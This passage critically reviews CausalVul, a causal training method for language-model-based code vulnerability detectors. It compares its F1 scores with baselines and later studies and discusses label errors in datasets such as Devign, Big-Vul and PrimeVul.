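CausalVul raised most of the F1 scores in Rahman and colleagues' tests, by a few hundredths on ordinary code and by much more on some altered code. A later independent comparison also found higher F1 scores, but no significant evidence that the detectors relied more on the vulnerable lines. Other studies have since cast doubt on the datasets, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

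### Scores on three kinds of test

Rahman and colleagues tested each detector on its own dataset's test set, on altered code and on the other dataset. Each cell in the table starts with the vanilla model's F1. After the arrow is the range of CausalVul's F1 scores, from its worst setting to its best. A setting is a way of choosing the partner functions in training. The scores are averages over three training runs, so the vanilla figures differ slightly from those given earlier.

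| Encoder and training data | Ordinary test | PerturbAPI | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.61 → 0.63–0.66 | 0.52 → 0.52–0.62 | 0.11 → 0.12–0.13 |
| CodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.38 → 0.40–0.41 | 0.10 → 0.10–0.13 | 0.08 → 0.15–0.18 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Devign | 0.63 → 0.62–0.66 | 0.47 → 0.35–0.52 | 0.11 → 0.11 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.38 → 0.38–0.41 | 0.09 → 0.09–0.11 | 0.10 → 0.10–0.14 |
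| UniXcoder, Devign | 0.64 → 0.64–0.68 | 0.35 → 0.45–0.57 | 0.10 → 0.12 |
| UniXcoder, Big-Vul | 0.39 → 0.40–0.41 | 0.09 → 0.13–0.14 | 0.07 → 0.11–0.21 |

On ordinary code, the best settings raised CodeBERT's score from 0.61 to 0.66 on Devign and from 0.38 to 0.41 on Big-Vul. Rahman and colleagues write that CausalVul beat the vanilla models in all settings, but their figures show gains in 30 of 36 comparisons, with five ties and one loss. They don't report how much the scores varied between runs, so some of the gains of 0.01 or 0.02 could be due to chance.

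Any gain on ordinary code is surprising, because spurious names still predict the label there and a detector that ignores them should do slightly worse. Ray and her co-authors explain the gain by saying that CausalVul learns more causal signals, which make up for the loss. But API3, the setting with the best Devign scores for CodeBERT and UniXcoder, is also the only one that doesn't try to match the names in the two functions. If matching names is unnecessary, the gain may come from something simpler, such as training with a second input that keeps changing.

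UniXcoder had the largest gain on altered code, rising from 0.35 to 0.57 on Devign with misleading calls. CodeBERT rose from 0.52 to 0.62 on the same test. GraphCodeBERT improved to 0.52 under API3 but fell from 0.47 to 0.35 under API1 and to 0.39 under API2, so the method can also make a detector less robust.

CausalVul raised scores by at most 0.06 on Devign and 0.04 on Big-Vul when variable names were misleading. It raised UniXcoder's score on Devign from 0.22 to 0.31 when both edits were used together. CodeBERT's gain is unclear because its vanilla score is 0.52 in this comparison but 0.33 in an earlier table for what should be the same test. CodeBERT scored 0.55 with CausalVul, so the gain is either 0.03 or 0.22.

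Rahman and colleagues also count the altered functions that the vanilla model got wrong and CausalVul got right. For UniXcoder on Devign, there were 368. They don't say how many only the vanilla model got right, so the count doesn't show the net improvement.

Results on the other dataset depended on which one the detectors were trained on. When UniXcoder was trained on Big-Vul and tested on Devign, its F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.21, the 200% improvement the paper advertises. An F1 of 0.21 on Devign still means that it missed at least seven in ten of the functions labelled vulnerable. When detectors were trained on Devign and tested on Big-Vul, none gained more than 0.02, and GraphCodeBERT didn't change. The paper claims an improvement of up to 100% in this setting, but its table supports at most 20%.

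### The score for flagging everything

A program that flags every function has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of functions that are vulnerable. This formula gives the earlier baselines of about 0.11 on Big-Vul and between 0.62 and 0.69 on Devign, depending on whose count is right.

Even CausalVul's best Devign score, 0.68, is no higher than the top of that range. A detector with this score may still have learned something. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) trained a UniXcoder detector that had an F1 of 0.68 on Devign. It classified 69.3% of functions correctly, whereas flagging every function as vulnerable would be right only 45.6% of the time.

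A detector's F1 on Devign can rise simply because it flags more functions. Rahman and colleagues report that CausalVul gave vulnerable Devign functions higher probabilities than the vanilla models did. That would also happen if CausalVul gave all functions higher probabilities, and F1 alone can't show whether it got better at identifying vulnerable functions or just flagged more of everything.

On Big-Vul, the ordinary scores of about 0.4 are far above the 0.11 for flagging everything, so those detectors clearly learned something that predicts the labels. The scores on altered code are much less impressive. The paper's 100% improvement in robustness on Big-Vul is UniXcoder's rise from 0.05 to 0.10 under both edits, which is still below 0.11. The Devign-trained detectors scored 0.11 to 0.13 on Big-Vul, hardly better than flagging everything.

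### Does the averaging help?

Rahman and colleagues tested whether averaging over K = 40 random functions matters by comparing it with K = 1, using the function under test as its own partner. Their plots show that, on altered code, K = 40 gave more confident predictions in the right direction for both vulnerable and safe functions. They don't report F1 for this comparison.

The comparison also changes both the number of partners and whether a function is paired with itself. A version with one random partner, as in the earlier work on images, would show how much the averaging contributes.

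UniXcoder's performance on Devign also depended heavily on which encoder layer supplied M, the input meant to carry the names. The method uses the fourth layer, which gave an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the vanilla model. Taking M from any of the first three layers lowered F1 to between 0.55 and 0.57. The choice of layer barely changed CodeBERT's scores or any of the scores on Big-Vul.

This is odd if M is meant to supply names, because the earliest layers are closest to the raw text. The fourth-layer figures also match the results on the ordinary test set. If the researchers chose the layer by comparing test scores, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

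### Edits that the detector was not trained on

A detector can become robust to one kind of edit without becoming robust in general. Risse and Böhme tested six detectors with eleven edits, such as renaming a function's parameters, changing their order or adding a comment. On Devign, editing only the test code lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on average. Making the same edit in the training code recovered 69% of that loss. But when the training and test edits differed, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, which was worse than leaving the training code unedited. Training on a random mixture of the other edits helped, but didn't fully restore the original accuracy.

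Risse and Böhme did not test CausalVul, but they note that Ray and co-authors tested it only on the kinds of edit it was designed for. Risse and Böhme's finding doesn't necessarily apply to CausalVul, because CausalVul does not edit the function it is learning to classify. In two of its settings it edits nothing and only selects a suitable partner for that function.

The concern is still reasonable because each setting was tested against only the kind of misleading feature it targeted, either variables or calls. API3 puts common calls into dead code during training, much as PerturbAPI does in the test. Testing the variable settings on PerturbAPI, or any setting on reformatted code, would show whether the robustness extends further. The improvement from Big-Vul to Devign is some evidence that it does, since that test involved no artificial edits.

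Risse and Böhme also paired vulnerable Devign functions with their patched versions. After ordinary training, CodeBERT correctly classified 29% of the functions in these pairs, GraphCodeBERT 34% and UniXcoder 41%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Rahman and colleagues did not run this test on CausalVul, although it would have been a good way to check whether the method helps a detector recognise the flaw.

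### Do the detectors now rely on the flaw?

Tung, Du and colleagues (2025), in *UNTRUSTVUL*, looked at which lines of code the detectors relied on. They trained the same three encoders on Big-Vul, with and without CausalVul, and tested them on four datasets. They measured F1 and the overlap between the lines that contributed most to a prediction and the vulnerable lines.

Their measure, intersection over union, compares the lines a detector relies on with the lines that are vulnerable. It divides the number of lines in both groups by the number in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. If a detector relies on five lines, four lines are vulnerable, and two lines are in both groups, the score is 2/7, or about 0.29.

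These are the results for UniXcoder, with the vanilla model first and CausalVul second:

| Test data | F1 | Line overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.39 → 0.40 | 0.22 → 0.22 |
| MegaVul (real-world code) | 0.26 → 0.36 | 0.13 → 0.14 |
| SARD (mostly synthetic code) | 0.14 → 0.56 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| PrimeVul (real-world code) | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.12 → 0.15 |

Overall, CausalVul's gain in F1 was statistically significant and its gain in line overlap was not. On SARD, UniXcoder's F1 quadrupled while the overlap hardly moved. (GraphCodeBERT had no such jump on SARD, where its F1 went from 0.02 to 0.03.)

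If CausalVul learns more causal signals, as claimed, it should rely more on the lines of code that contain the flaw. F1 alone can't show whether it does.

The comparison may have missed a small improvement in overlap. For models of this type, Tung and colleagues find the important lines using attention, which is only an approximate guide to what drives a prediction. They also had to infer the vulnerable lines in real projects from patches.

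Tung and colleagues also compared CausalVul with their own method, which uses the same causal training but inserts irrelevant lines of any kind, whereas CausalVul targets only variable and API names. Their method generally did better on both measures, which suggests that names are only part of the problem. Its overlap on Big-Vul was still at most 0.27.

### Wrong labels and missing context

All of these scores rest on the assumptions that the labels are correct and that a function's own text is enough to judge it. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) checked both assumptions in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. They took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets and studied the patches and vulnerability reports for each. They confirmed a vulnerability in 47% of the Devign functions, 39% of those from Big-Vul and 65% of those from DiverseVul.

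In Devign, more than half of the wrong labels came from commits that had not fixed a vulnerability. In Big-Vul, wrong labels most often came from functions that had to change because of a fix elsewhere, for example to pass an extra argument.

Estimates of label accuracy depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Risse and Böhme had earlier confirmed the labels of 68 of 100 such Devign functions, while Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, confirmed only 24% of a sample of 50. Wrong labels affect vanilla and causal models alike, so they don't explain why CausalVul scored higher. But they mean that a higher score partly reflects better prediction of which functions a commit happened to change.

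More seriously, none of the 151 vulnerabilities that Risse and colleagues confirmed could be identified from the function alone. For instance, one function divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if that parameter is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function. The researchers also invented contexts that would make 82 of 90 functions labelled safe vulnerable.

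The memory leak in `av_fft_init`, the CausalVul paper's running example, has the same problem. `av_fft_init` allocates memory and calls another function, `ff_fft_init`, to prepare it. If `ff_fft_init` allocates more memory and then fails, that memory leaks unless `ff_fft_init` releases it. If the call succeeds, whether there is a leak depends on what the caller does with the pointer. The code of `av_fft_init` alone can't show whether memory leaks, so the CodeBERT detector's 0.95 probability must have been based on something other than a demonstrated leak.

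This also undermines the theory behind CausalVul, which assumes that the encoder's representation of a function includes the causal features. If part of the cause is in another function, an encoder that reads only one function cannot capture it.

Such a detector could still be useful as a rough guide. Code that divides by an unchecked number is riskier than code that checks it first, even if some callers make the check unnecessary. But high benchmark scores are weak evidence that detectors have learned to recognize such risks. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the number of times each word appeared in a function. Its F1 was 0.62 on Devign and 0.86 on Big-Vul, compared with 0.68 and 0.96 for the best published detectors. On DiverseVul, it scored only 0.11, compared with 0.48.

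The Devign F1 is unremarkable. Risse and colleagues report that 47.9% of the functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function would score 0.65. Accuracy is more informative, at 63% for the word counts and 68% for the best detector. This shows how far a detector can get without any knowledge of how the code works, but it doesn't prove that larger detectors use the same cues. The 0.86 on Big-Vul is not comparable with CausalVul's 0.41, because scores on that dataset vary widely between papers. CodeBERT scored 0.38 in the CausalVul paper and 0.63 in Ding and colleagues' tests.

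### Ray's later work

Ray co-wrote that study with Ding and colleagues. It introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. To reduce wrong labels, the team called a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function changed by a security fix, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. When they checked samples by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were correct. They also removed duplicates, trained detectors on older code and tested them on newer code.

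Ding and colleagues trained and tested StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, on Big-Vul, where it had an F1 of 0.68. The same trained model scored 0.03 on PrimeVul, where flagging everything as vulnerable would score about 0.05. Training on PrimeVul raised StarCoder2's score there to 0.18, and UniXcoder trained the same way scored 0.21. When trained on Big-Vul, UniXcoder scored only 0.02 on PrimeVul in Ding and colleagues' tests, but 0.28 in Tung and colleagues' comparison. The two groups presumably prepared the data differently, so it is safer to compare scores within each paper.

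Ding and colleagues also tested models on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, classified both functions correctly in 12.9% of pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. GPT-4 is now old, but researchers still use the pairs. In *CLEAR*, Yun, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had several language-model agents debate each function using a graph of how past vulnerabilities arose. CLEAR's share of correctly classified C/C++ pairs was more than double that of the best earlier system.

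Ding and colleagues concluded that judging a function in isolation may be impossible, and recommended giving detectors more of the surrounding program. Ray's more recent projects go further in that direction. According to *Code Security and Vulnerability Detection*, a page from Ray's ARiSE Lab, the 2025 system FaultLine uses language-model agents to write exploits that prove a vulnerability exists. A working exploit is much better evidence than a label taken from a commit because it has to succeed in the real program, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the code is safe.

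Ray's abstract for an October 2025 talk, in Iowa State University's *CS Colloquium* (2025), describes agents that debug and repair code by combining machine learning with program analysis. The agents use the order in which statements can run, the way data moves between them, and records of the program's execution. Other groups are applying similar ideas to whole projects. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), agents take a project's source code and the suspected location of a flaw, then use static and dynamic analysis to build a proof that the flaw is real.
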